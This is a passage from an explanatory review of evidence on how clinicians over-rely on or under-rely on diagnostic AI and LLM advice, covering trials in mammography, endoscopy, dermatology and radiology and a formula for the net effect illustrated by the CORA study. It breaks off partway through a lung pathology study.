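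Three physicians scored the participants' answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence cited and the next steps proposed, without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and in 76.1% with the flawed set.

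Both groups had sound advice on three of the cases. If they did equally well on those, the whole difference came from the three altered cases, where it would have been about 28 points. The physicians were also free to ignore ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in each group consulted it. The average therefore probably understates the effect on those who read the flawed advice.

The trial had no untrained group, so it is weak evidence about training; the physicians might have done even worse without the course. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether the physicians with the flawed set did worse than they would have done alone. It shows that physicians recently taught to judge an LLM's output missed many serious errors in it, even though they had other references available.

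### Learning from a program's mistakes

Clinicians might still learn a program's weaknesses by using it and seeing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. The experiments concern treatment, not diagnosis, but they address whether doctors notice when their own results contradict an AI's label for a patient.

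In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. They saw only an AI's label classifying each patient as highly or weakly sensitive to a new drug. They decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were unrelated to the drug's effect, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

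The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of those labelled "weakly sensitive". Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the "weakly sensitive" ones.

The physicians' choices help explain why they did not notice the error. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 19 of those 30 would have recovered on average, compared with about 14 of the 30 "weakly sensitive" patients. Anyone who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare the treated patients in the two groups.

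In the second experiment, with another 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. Patients recovered 70% of the time with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. This time the two groups recovered equally often, so counting the recoveries in each would have given the physicians reason to doubt the labels.

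The physicians knew nothing about the disease beyond the AI classification, and doctors normally have good reason to trust an established classification over a few dozen cases of their own. It would therefore be unfair to call the physicians careless. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been a sensible strategy, but argue that the recoveries should at least have affected the ratings.

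The experiments also had no group that received labels from a human source, so they don't show that physicians give AI labels special weight. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, using labels that weren't attributed to an AI. And in the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable were no more influenced by its labels than the others. But the task was much easier than real diagnosis in one respect, because the physicians learned every patient's outcome immediately. A radiologist who wrongly passes a mammogram as clear may not learn of the mistake for two years, if ever.

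### Missing what the software leaves unmarked

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* also notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with ten readers from the English breast screening programme who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial program, Lunit, which marked any area with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100.

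The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the software got wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms and put false marks on another 14. On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (about ten cancers) without the software to 39% (five or six) with it.

False marks had no such effect. For the 14 healthy women with false marks, specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it, so the readers raised fewer false alarms. Dratsch and colleagues found the opposite. The difference may come from how easy a suggestion is to check. An experienced reader can look at a marked spot and dismiss it, but a suggested BI-RADS rating doesn't point to anything in particular. The aneurysm study fits this explanation if inexperienced readers were less able to recognise a harmless variation once the program had marked it.

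Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers partly to reduced searching. They say in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) that readers made less effort and paused less often when the program had not highlighted the right area. The eye-tracking data support this only weakly. On the missed cancers, the readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the software and 0.47 without it. A reduction of about 6% seems too small to explain a loss of almost half the cancers. Some readers may have looked straight at the tumour and decided it was probably nothing because the program had not marked it.

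Something other than automation bias could also explain these results. All the readers saw the mammograms first without the software and then with it. If they had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, they would have found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which is what happened in these two sets of cases. The researchers could have tested for this by having half the readers start with the software. Hall also lists the use of a single program and the readers' limited experience with AI among the study's limitations.

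The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes an eye-tracking study with results more favourable to AI support. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. They were more accurate overall with AI support, with no clear change in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time. These results are compatible with those of Taib and colleagues, because an average over all the cancers may not show worse performance on the few that the software missed.

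The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that automation bias is particularly dangerous because radiologists can tell when they are tired but cannot feel the bias. There is some evidence that clinicians are partly aware of it. The physicians in Gaube and colleagues' experiment were less confident in their diagnoses when these were wrong, but they often gave the wrong diagnosis anyway.

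Software developers also find it difficult to reduce omission errors without adding more marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes Taib and colleagues as advising vendors to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks, but to avoid adding more marks, which slow readers down. The simplest way to make a given program miss fewer cancers is to lower its threshold, but that produces more marks, which was the weakness of the older mammography aids.

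### Loss of unaided skill

The errors described so far happen while the clinician is using the software. Regular use might also make clinicians worse when they work without it. Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and found only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), that had measured this directly.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced software for detecting polyps. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower in the later period.

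The doctors may have become used to waiting for the software to draw a box on the screen, and so searched less thoroughly without it. But a before-and-after comparison cannot establish this, because the patients may have differed between the two periods in ways the adjustment did not account for, or something else may have changed at the centres. A comparison group of endoscopists who never had the software would have helped, as would several years of earlier data showing how much the detection rate normally varies from season to season.

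Even if the software did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may still have been able to recognise an adenoma but looked less carefully, in which case a reminder or a few weeks without the software might restore their performance. Three months of data cannot show whether the change was a temporary habit or a lasting loss of skill.

In the Danish colonoscopy trial, the same hospitals alternated between working with and without the software. If using the software makes doctors less careful in the weeks without it, their detection rate in those weeks is lower than it would have been had they never used it, and the trial exaggerates the software's benefit.

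How much a loss of skill would matter depends on how often doctors have to work without the software. A 6-point fall is smaller than the gain of 9 to 14 points in the trials by Wang and Repici, so a centre that uses the software for every patient could still have a net gain. Patients would be worse off when the system is down, when their doctor moves to a hospital that doesn't have it, or when they have a growth that the software fails to recognise.

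Some doctors expect certain skills to become unnecessary. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports a debate on this at a health conference. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon, recalled fearing that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He said the technology improved over the next 15 to 20 years until surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery. Eric Poon of Duke Health was more concerned, and said that when AI isn't available, "everybody is uncomfortable".

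Chehade's comparison works less well for diagnosis. Surgeons can usually see when keyhole surgery is failing and call someone who knows the older method. A radiologist who no longer searches carefully gets no such warning when the software misses a tumour, because the scan looks clear to anyone without the skill to find the tumour unaided.

### How far the experiments apply to practice

Defenders of diagnostic software rightly object that, in most of these experiments, researchers made the software wrong far more often than it would be in practice. The advice was wrong in 25% of cases in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, 30% in the main set used by Dratsch and colleagues, 47% in the eye-tracking study and 50% for the Pakistani physicians with the flawed set. Researchers do this because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to observe enough mistakes, but as a result their findings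 are not reliable estimates of harm in ordinary practice.

Wrong suggestions reduce average accuracy less when they are rarer. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were about 60 percentage points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong than when it was correct. With 30% of suggestions wrong, this lowers their average accuracy by 18 points compared with a program that is always right. With 2% wrong, the reduction would be about 1 point.

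The effect of omission errors in breast screening can be estimated in a similar way. In the Norwegian study of about a million mammograms, 7% of the cancers that radiologists had found were outside the tenth of scans with the highest AI scores, so radiologists might miss them by relying on the software. In a programme that finds 50 cancers per 10,000 women, 3.5 would be in this group. If radiologists missed 45% of those, the same proportional drop as in the eye-tracking study, the programme would find one or two fewer cancers per 10,000 women. In MASAI, radiologists found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women with AI support, a figure that already includes the effect of any omission errors.

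This rough estimate assumes that radiologists are as likely to follow a wrong suggestion in practice as in an experiment. They might be less likely to do so because real patients are at stake, or more likely because they trust the program more. A radiologist who has seen a program perform well for a year has more reason to trust it than one who has seen ten correct suggestions, and the participants in these experiments may have grown suspicious after several obvious mistakes. Some software in clinical use, such as the sepsis model, is also less accurate than the breast screening programs.

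Studies of errors that arose in practice, rather than being planted by researchers, confirm that clinicians follow wrong suggestions. *Black Box Warning* describes one such study, of machines that print an interpretation on a patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. When the machine wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in about a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the heart rhythm or prevent clots, which can cause serious harm. Still, clinicians caught the error in about three-quarters of cases, a much better record than the radiologists in Dratsch's study had with wrong suggestions.

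Another objection is that human advice misleads people just as easily. Gaube and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays each, with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis for each X-ray. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI and half from an experienced radiologist.

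Both groups of physicians were far less accurate with wrong advice, and the supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to their diagnoses. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not protect them from wrong advice, which suggests that a clinician's stated distrust of AI is a poor guide to what they will do. On average, 28% of the radiologists got both of the wrongly advised cases wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Wrong advice seemed especially harmful when the problem on the X-ray was in a known blind spot, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs.

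These results make it doubtful that physicians defer to machines in particular. Much of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to agree with advice, especially advice that arrives before the physician has looked at the case. The software can still do harm because of its reach. A radiologist might ask a colleague about a few difficult scans a day, but a program can offer an opinion on all of them. A flaw in a widely used program also affects more patients than one colleague's blind spot, because it is present in every hospital that has bought the program.

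Evidence on LLMs from live care is still scarce, and one trial found no sign of automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without support from a chatbot called PreA. If the doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments, the two sets of notes should have differed. A computer classifier could hardly tell them apart, and the diagnoses, tests ordered and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. However, the notes would also have been similar if the doctors had paid little attention to the chatbot, including when it was right.

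## The case that clinicians ignore too much good advice

Doctors can also misdiagnose patients by paying too little attention to software. Proponents of the third view argue that this under-reliance does more harm than automation bias wherever the software is more accurate than the person using it. Suppose a program is right in 90 of 100 cases, a doctor is right in 70, and both are right in 65. The program could correct the doctor in 25 cases and mislead them in 5. A doctor who accepted every suggestion would therefore make 20 fewer errors than one who rejected them all. A doctor who always knew which of the two was right would make 95 correct diagnoses, but proponents of this view doubt that doctors can tell.

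Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol made this argument in a New York Times essay, excerpted in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025). They wrote that physicians still doubt AI's usefulness, and that simply giving it to them doesn't work. The two would rather divide some tasks between doctors and software than have both work on the same one. An opinion piece from the medical journal JAMA, hosted by the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, goes further. It argues that in the "cognitive" parts of medicine, AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians do, whether or not the physicians use AI.

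### The GPT-4 trial

The argument gained prominence with a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023 they gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works; the other half had only the reference works. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

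Clinicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers ran the cases through GPT-4 alone three times, its median score was 92%. The cases came from real patients but had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

The physicians may have seen the right answers and rejected them, but the trial did not measure the cause. They didn't record a diagnosis before consulting GPT-4, so we can't tell how often they turned down a good suggestion. All 22 surviving chat logs show that physicians used GPT-4, but they may have asked it poor questions. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, whereas 16 of the 25 physicians with access had never used ChatGPT or had used it less than once a month. Goh and colleagues suggest prompting as an explanation,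 but they didn't test it.

The scoring may also have widened the gap. Physicians got no points for anything they left out, and they had about ten minutes per case, while an LLM can fill in every box in seconds. GPT-4's 92% is a score for thorough written answers on only six cases, not the share of cases it diagnosed correctly. It scored 16 points higher than the physicians working without it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

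### How newer models compare with physicians

A Harvard-led group has since tested later OpenAI models. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the same six cases to o1-preview, which had a median score of 97%. With so few cases, even its 18.6-point lead over the physicians who had used GPT-4 was not statistically significant.

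Their comparison on emergency patients is more persuasive. They gave the text of 76 patients' records from a Boston hospital to o1, the full version of the model, and to two senior physicians. Each listed possible diagnoses at three stages of the patient's visit. Two other physicians scored the lists and could hardly ever tell which ones came from a machine.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
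|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

*Share of lists with the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.*

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. By the time of admission, it was ahead of the better physician by only two patients, while the two physicians differed from each other by seven. A comparison with two physicians is weak evidence about physicians in general.

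Brodeur and colleagues also used a separate set of teaching cases to study diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, and found that o1-preview had no significant advantage over physicians. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur also warns that a model can put the right diagnosis first and still propose needless tests that could harm the patient.

OpenAI has since replaced o1. In August 2026, Medical Economics listed several other comparisons that favoured AI, in which Google's AMIE did better than physicians in simulated examinations and OpenAI's o3 had the highest diagnosis rate on complex cases. There is less evidence on how more recent models compare with doctors. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, compared eight of these models on published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, and GPT-5.6-Sol came first on every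 component assessed. But no physicians wrote opinions for comparison, and another LLM, calibrated against physicians' ratings, did the grading.

The physicians in the emergency comparison had no AI advice to reject, so none of this is evidence of under-reliance. It does mean that ignoring good advice would do more harm as the models improve.

### Correct advice rejected

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured under-reliance directly. They showed 223 dermatologists 24 pictures of skin lesions. The dermatologists rated each lesion from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant) on a slider, then saw an AI rating and could revise their own. The researchers made the AI ratings right for 19 lesions and wrong for 5, and told the dermatologists that the system was about 80%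 accurate.

In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the software was right. The dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 of these (a relative AI reliance of 10%). In another 569 cases, the dermatologist was right and the software was wrong, and they kept the right answer in 487 (86%). Accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, whereas copying the software every time would have given 79%. Dermatologists missed 1,245 correct answers by sticking to their own judgement and lost 82 by following bad advice.

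This is the clearest evidence for the third view, though the scoring exaggerates it somewhat. Küper and colleagues counted a rating as correct only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. A dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 on a melanoma had taken much of the advice but was still counted as rejecting it. However, the average dermatologist moved only about a tenth of the way towards the software's rating, so most of them did give it little weight.

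The clinicians may have had some reason to ignore the advice. The researchers chose the five wrong ratings at random, regardless of difficulty, so the software probably made some mistakes that a dermatologist would find absurd. A real program might err mostly on lesions that are hard for everyone, and its users might trust it more.

The dermatologists who trusted the software more corrected more of their own errors, but they also gave up more right answers. With software this accurate, more trust would still have done more good than harm.

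Radiologists in a larger experiment did respond to the software, but their accuracy did not improve on average. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers judged accuracy against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

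The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to those predictions but were no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

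The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is in a patient with the condition than in one without it. Someone who weighed everything correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. For the radiologists, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. If a radiologist thinks the odds are even, and the AI's prediction is ten times more likely when the condition is present and adds entirely new information, the odds should rise to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. With a weight of 0.26, they rise only to about 1.8 to 1, or 65%.

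Underweighting alone would have wasted some of the AI's benefit, but it would not have made anyone's diagnoses worse. The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and suspects disease, and the AI then gives a probability of 40%. Since most patients don't have the condition, 40% looks like further evidence of disease. But that figure is partly based on the same shadow, so it may be a reason for the radiologist to lower their estimate.

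As a result, the predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that nothing was wrong and did harm when they were uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This only partly supports the third view. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but persuading them to trust it more would not stop them from counting the same evidence twice. The AI was an academic program from 2019 that read only the image, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to generative AI.

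### Clinicians who took the advice

Physicians changed their minds much more readily in Goh, Bunning and colleagues' (2025) *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. Fifty US physicians watched a video of a patient with possible heart symptoms. The patient was played by a white man for half of them and by a Black woman for the other half. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After each answer they saw GPT-4's advice or asked it their own questions, and could then revise their answer. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman.

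Many of the gains came from the first question. Only 12% of the physicians had initially chosen the recommended answer, to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. This is good evidence that physicians don't always stick to their first answer. But it comes from a single case, and no group got a second chance without GPT-4, so some of the revisions may be due to further thought. The physicians also knew that the study was about AI's influence on their decisions, and a researcher was watching them.

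The gap between AI alone and physicians using AI also nearly disappears in five cases about how to manage a patient. Brodeur and colleagues give the median scores from that earlier trial as 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for physicians using it and 34% for physicians without it. In a newer trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised by Bokov and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether its diagnosis came before or after theirs, but the combination was not clearly better than AI alone.

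Some clinicians instead accept too much bad advice. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject an LLM's recommendations on 21 written cases. The participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected only 16% of the correct ones. Because the recommendations were wrong more often than right, and nurses do not normally make diagnoses, the result is weak evidence about specialists. It does suggest that under-reliance is not a general trait of healthcare workers.

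The form of the advice may explain some of these differences. The dermatologists saw only a number, which they could check only by looking at the lesion again. GPT-4 gave its reasons in words, which physicians could compare with what they knew of the guidelines. None of these experiments compared the two forms directly, and written advice also misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial.

### Separate roles

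If clinicians can't tell when to accept a suggestion, one solution is to stop asking them to. Rajpurkar and Topol proposed this for radiology in an editorial. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* quotes Rajpurkar as saying, "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." The editorial describes three ways to divide the work:

- The AI goes first, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
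- The radiologist interprets the scan first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

In the first two arrangements, the AI does supporting work and the radiologist makes the diagnosis. The third removes the human from some diagnoses. For instance, an AI might clear the normal chest X-rays and pass the abnormal ones to a radiologist. Radiology Today quotes Rajpurkar as calling this arrangement the most promising. MASAI did not go this far, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

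Agarwal, Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI in their experiment. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing, and used the AI's prediction to decide who read each case. The AI did better alone than radiologists did with its help when it predicted with confidence that a finding was absent, but radiologists did better without seeing its prediction when that prediction was uncertain. The best policy therefore rarely had radiologists read a case with the AI's help. If missing a finding is serious enough, radiologists would handle about half of the cases, mostly unaided.

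This result is calculated from experimental data, not from a trial of the policy. It also assumes that radiologists would keep making the same mistakes. If training could teach them to combine the two sources of evidence properly, shared reading would be the best choice for many more patients.

Software already screens for diabetic eye disease on its own. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and a program called IDx-DR decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes the trial that led the US Food and Drug Administration to authorise the program in 2018. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease. Measured against a specialist centre's detailed imaging and grading, the program had a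 sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for more-than-mild disease. It could give a result for 96.1% of patients.

About 24% of the participants had such disease. Among 1,000 similar patients with usable photographs, the program would correctly refer about 208, miss about 30 who needed referral and refer about 71 who didn't. Those 30 misses matter less if the alternative is no examination. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review, notes that too few patients get screened because eye specialists are scarce, doctors fail to refer people and patients don't go. It adds that the manufacturer reports use in more than 1,000 clinics and accepts legal liability for the program's results.

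Few diagnostic tasks are this well suited to software. The program is used to answer one question from one kind of photograph, and a specialist makes the final diagnosis for every patient it refers. An emergency doctor faces hundreds of possible diseases and has to decide what information to gather. Rajpurkar himself says "We're not there yet" about AI that could handle a senior trainee's range of work.

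### Tidied cases and unchecked errors

Most comparisons between LLMs and physicians use vignettes, which give the software an advantage because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient, ordered sensible tests and left out most of what turned out not to matter. In the chest pain experiment, the physicians had to spot a subtle change on a heart tracing, and some seem to have missed it, while GPT-4 received a sentence stating that the change was there. Goh and colleagues think this made little difference, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without the change, but in another case such help could easily decide the result.

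In the emergency study, Brodeur and colleagues partly addressed this objection by using the records as they stood. But nurses and doctors had written those records, and the model's improvement between triage and admission depended on examinations and tests that people had carried out in the meantime. The two physicians it was compared with also worked from text alone, so they couldn't see how ill the patient looked or ask another question. The study shows that o1 can diagnose from a record better than those two physicians could, but not that it would do better than a doctor at the bedside, whose most urgent decisions are often about who needs treatment first and who can go home.

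Dividing up the cases also means that nobody catches the software's errors on the cases it handles alone. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a review, argues that well-designed separate roles may let humans and AI make up for each other's weaknesses, since their errors only partly overlap. But partial overlap is also a reason to have both examine the same case. In PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers in scans the software had labelled "normal", and these would have been missed if the software had cleared scans by itself.

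Rishi Seth of Rad AI, a company that sells software for radiologists, also argues in AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that replacing radiologists shifts the risk to patients. In a survey covered by eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians wanted doctors to keep the final say over AI recommendations. Seth and the physicians have a commercial or professional interest in keeping doctors involved, but that interest doesn't reduce the risk to patients.

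Experiments on automation bias suggest that having a human check every case is often a weak safeguard, and there are others. A clinic could have specialists re-read a random sample of the cases that the software cleared, which would reveal a rising error rate. Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes that track patient outcomes, and possibly independent bodies to certify the software for clinical use. Accepting liability gives a manufacturer a reason to prevent errors and may lead to compensation for a patient who loses their sight, but it doesn't find the missed disease in time to treat it.

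## Do suggestions correct more errors than they introduce?

Researchers who worry about automation bias count the correct diagnoses that clinicians abandon, while those who worry about under-reliance count the correct suggestions that clinicians reject. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites evidence for both concerns: an experiment in which biased predictions made clinicians less accurate, and studies in which rejecting good advice was the more common and more harmful mistake. Clinicians can make both mistakes with the same program, so whether it improves their diagnoses overall depends on how often they make each one.

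### A formula for the net effect

A suggestion matters most when either the clinician or the software is right and the other is wrong. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the clinician, working alone, is wrong and the software is right. Let *q* be the share in which the clinician is right and the software is wrong. As before, relative AI reliance is the proportion of the *p* cases that the clinician corrects, and relative self-reliance is the proportion of the *q* cases in which they keep the right answer. Then:

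change in accuracy ≈ *p* × relative AI reliance − *q* × (1 − relative self-reliance)

In the earlier example of a program that could correct a doctor in 25 of 100 cases and mislead them in 5, *p* is 25% and *q* is 5%. If the doctor accepts 60% of the useful corrections and resists 60% of the misleading ones, they gain 15 right answers and lose 2.

To calculate the two rates, researchers need the clinician's first answer, the software's answer, the clinician's final answer and the correct answer. Many have measured only how often clinicians agree with the software. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that by this measure, more agreement always looks like better reliance. Agreement also includes cases in which the clinician would have given the same answer without the software.

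### The CORA study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded all the data needed for the formula. They built CORA, a program that answers questions using passages it finds in dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and cites those passages. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer, saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own.

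| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 |

Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

CORA was right in 171 of the 215 decisions that the physicians had first got wrong, so *p* is 23.2%. They switched to the right answer in 110 of the 171, a relative AI reliance of 64.3%. CORA was wrong in 48 of the decisions they had got right, so *q* is 6.5%. They kept the right answer in 31 of the 48, a relative self-reliance of 64.6%. The formula then gives:

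23.2 × 0.643 − 6.5 × 0.354 = 12.6 percentage points

The observed gain was 11.8 points. It differs from the formula's result because physicians abandoned six correct answers even though CORA agreed with them. The formula leaves these out because they involved no wrong suggestion.

The physicians would have been right in 87.5% of decisions if they had always copied CORA, and in 94.0% if they had always known which answer to trust. They missed 61 right answers by rejecting good advice and 17 by following bad advice.

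CORA may not account for all of the gain. Every physician answered first alone and then with CORA, so some might have corrected themselves on a second look without help. The questions also favoured CORA. Most came from public exam collections that the underlying LLM may have been trained on, and Chanda and colleagues used only the questions for which CORA rated the evidence it had found as sufficient, fewer than half of the total. On open-ended questions about newly published cases, the same LLM with the same kind of search answered 62.2% correctly. Open-ended questions are harder than multiple-choice ones, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but CORA would probably make more mistakes in a clinic than it did in the experiment.

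### The break-even point

Suggestions do net harm when the losses in the formula exceed the gains. Rearranged, this happens when

*q* / *p* > relative AI reliance / (1 − relative self-reliance)

At the rates in the CORA study, the right-hand side is 0.643 / 0.354, or about 1.8. CORA would have made the physicians less accurate only if the cases where it could mislead them had outnumbered the cases where it could correct them by more than about 1.8 to 1. The actual ratio was 0.28 to 1.

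This break-even ratio also indicates how well clinicians tell right suggestions from wrong ones. A clinician who switches as often for a wrong suggestion as for a right one has a ratio of 1. Because *p* − *q* is the software's accuracy minus the clinician's, this clinician gains only from software more accurate than they are. With a ratio of 1.8, clinicians can gain even from software somewhat less accurate than they are.

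Suppose a clinician is right in 80% of cases, the software is right in 70%, and their errors are unrelated. Then *p* is 14% (0.2 × 0.7) and *q* is 24% (0.8 × 0.3), so *q* / *p* is about 1.7, just below the break-even point. Per 100 patients, the clinician would correct 9.0 errors but make 8.5 new ones that they would not have made alone. A study that reported only average accuracy would find almost no effect, because the new errors nearly cancel out the corrections.

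This calculation assumes that clinicians behave the same way however good the software is. A clinician who has noticed several mistakes in a program's advice will probably become slower to accept its suggestions, whether they are right or wrong.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

The overall rates in the CORA study conceal a large difference between answers that seemed well supported and answers that did not.

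| Physician's view of the citations | CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost never gave up a right answer for a wrong one unless a citation seemed to support CORA's answer. When one did, they switched from right to wrong in 15 of 23 cases (65%), nearly as often as they switched from wrong to right (77%), which lowers the break-even ratio from about 4.3 to 1.2.

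Citations were still a useful signal on average, because the answers they seemed to support were usually right. In these cases, physicians corrected 93 errors and changed 15 right answers to wrong ones. But this result seems to weaken the common reassurance that doctors can check an LLM's sources, since these physicians had just read and judged the passages. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer.

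The evidence is thin because it rests on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%, and for the 92.0% from 79% to 100%. The citations also may not have caused the difference. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have been more inclined to see support for it. Chanda and colleagues propose testing this with an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, merely share their topic or contradict them.

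### Pathologists who read the same slides twice

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a much more accurate program in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*. Eight pathologists at one Chinese hospital each diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with the program's prediction and once without it, with a four-week break in between. Half of the pathologists started with the program. The tasks included deciding whether tissue taken during an operation was cancerous and which organ a tumour had spread from. Accuracy was 83.2% without the program and 91.7% with it, over 5,264 pairs of readings.

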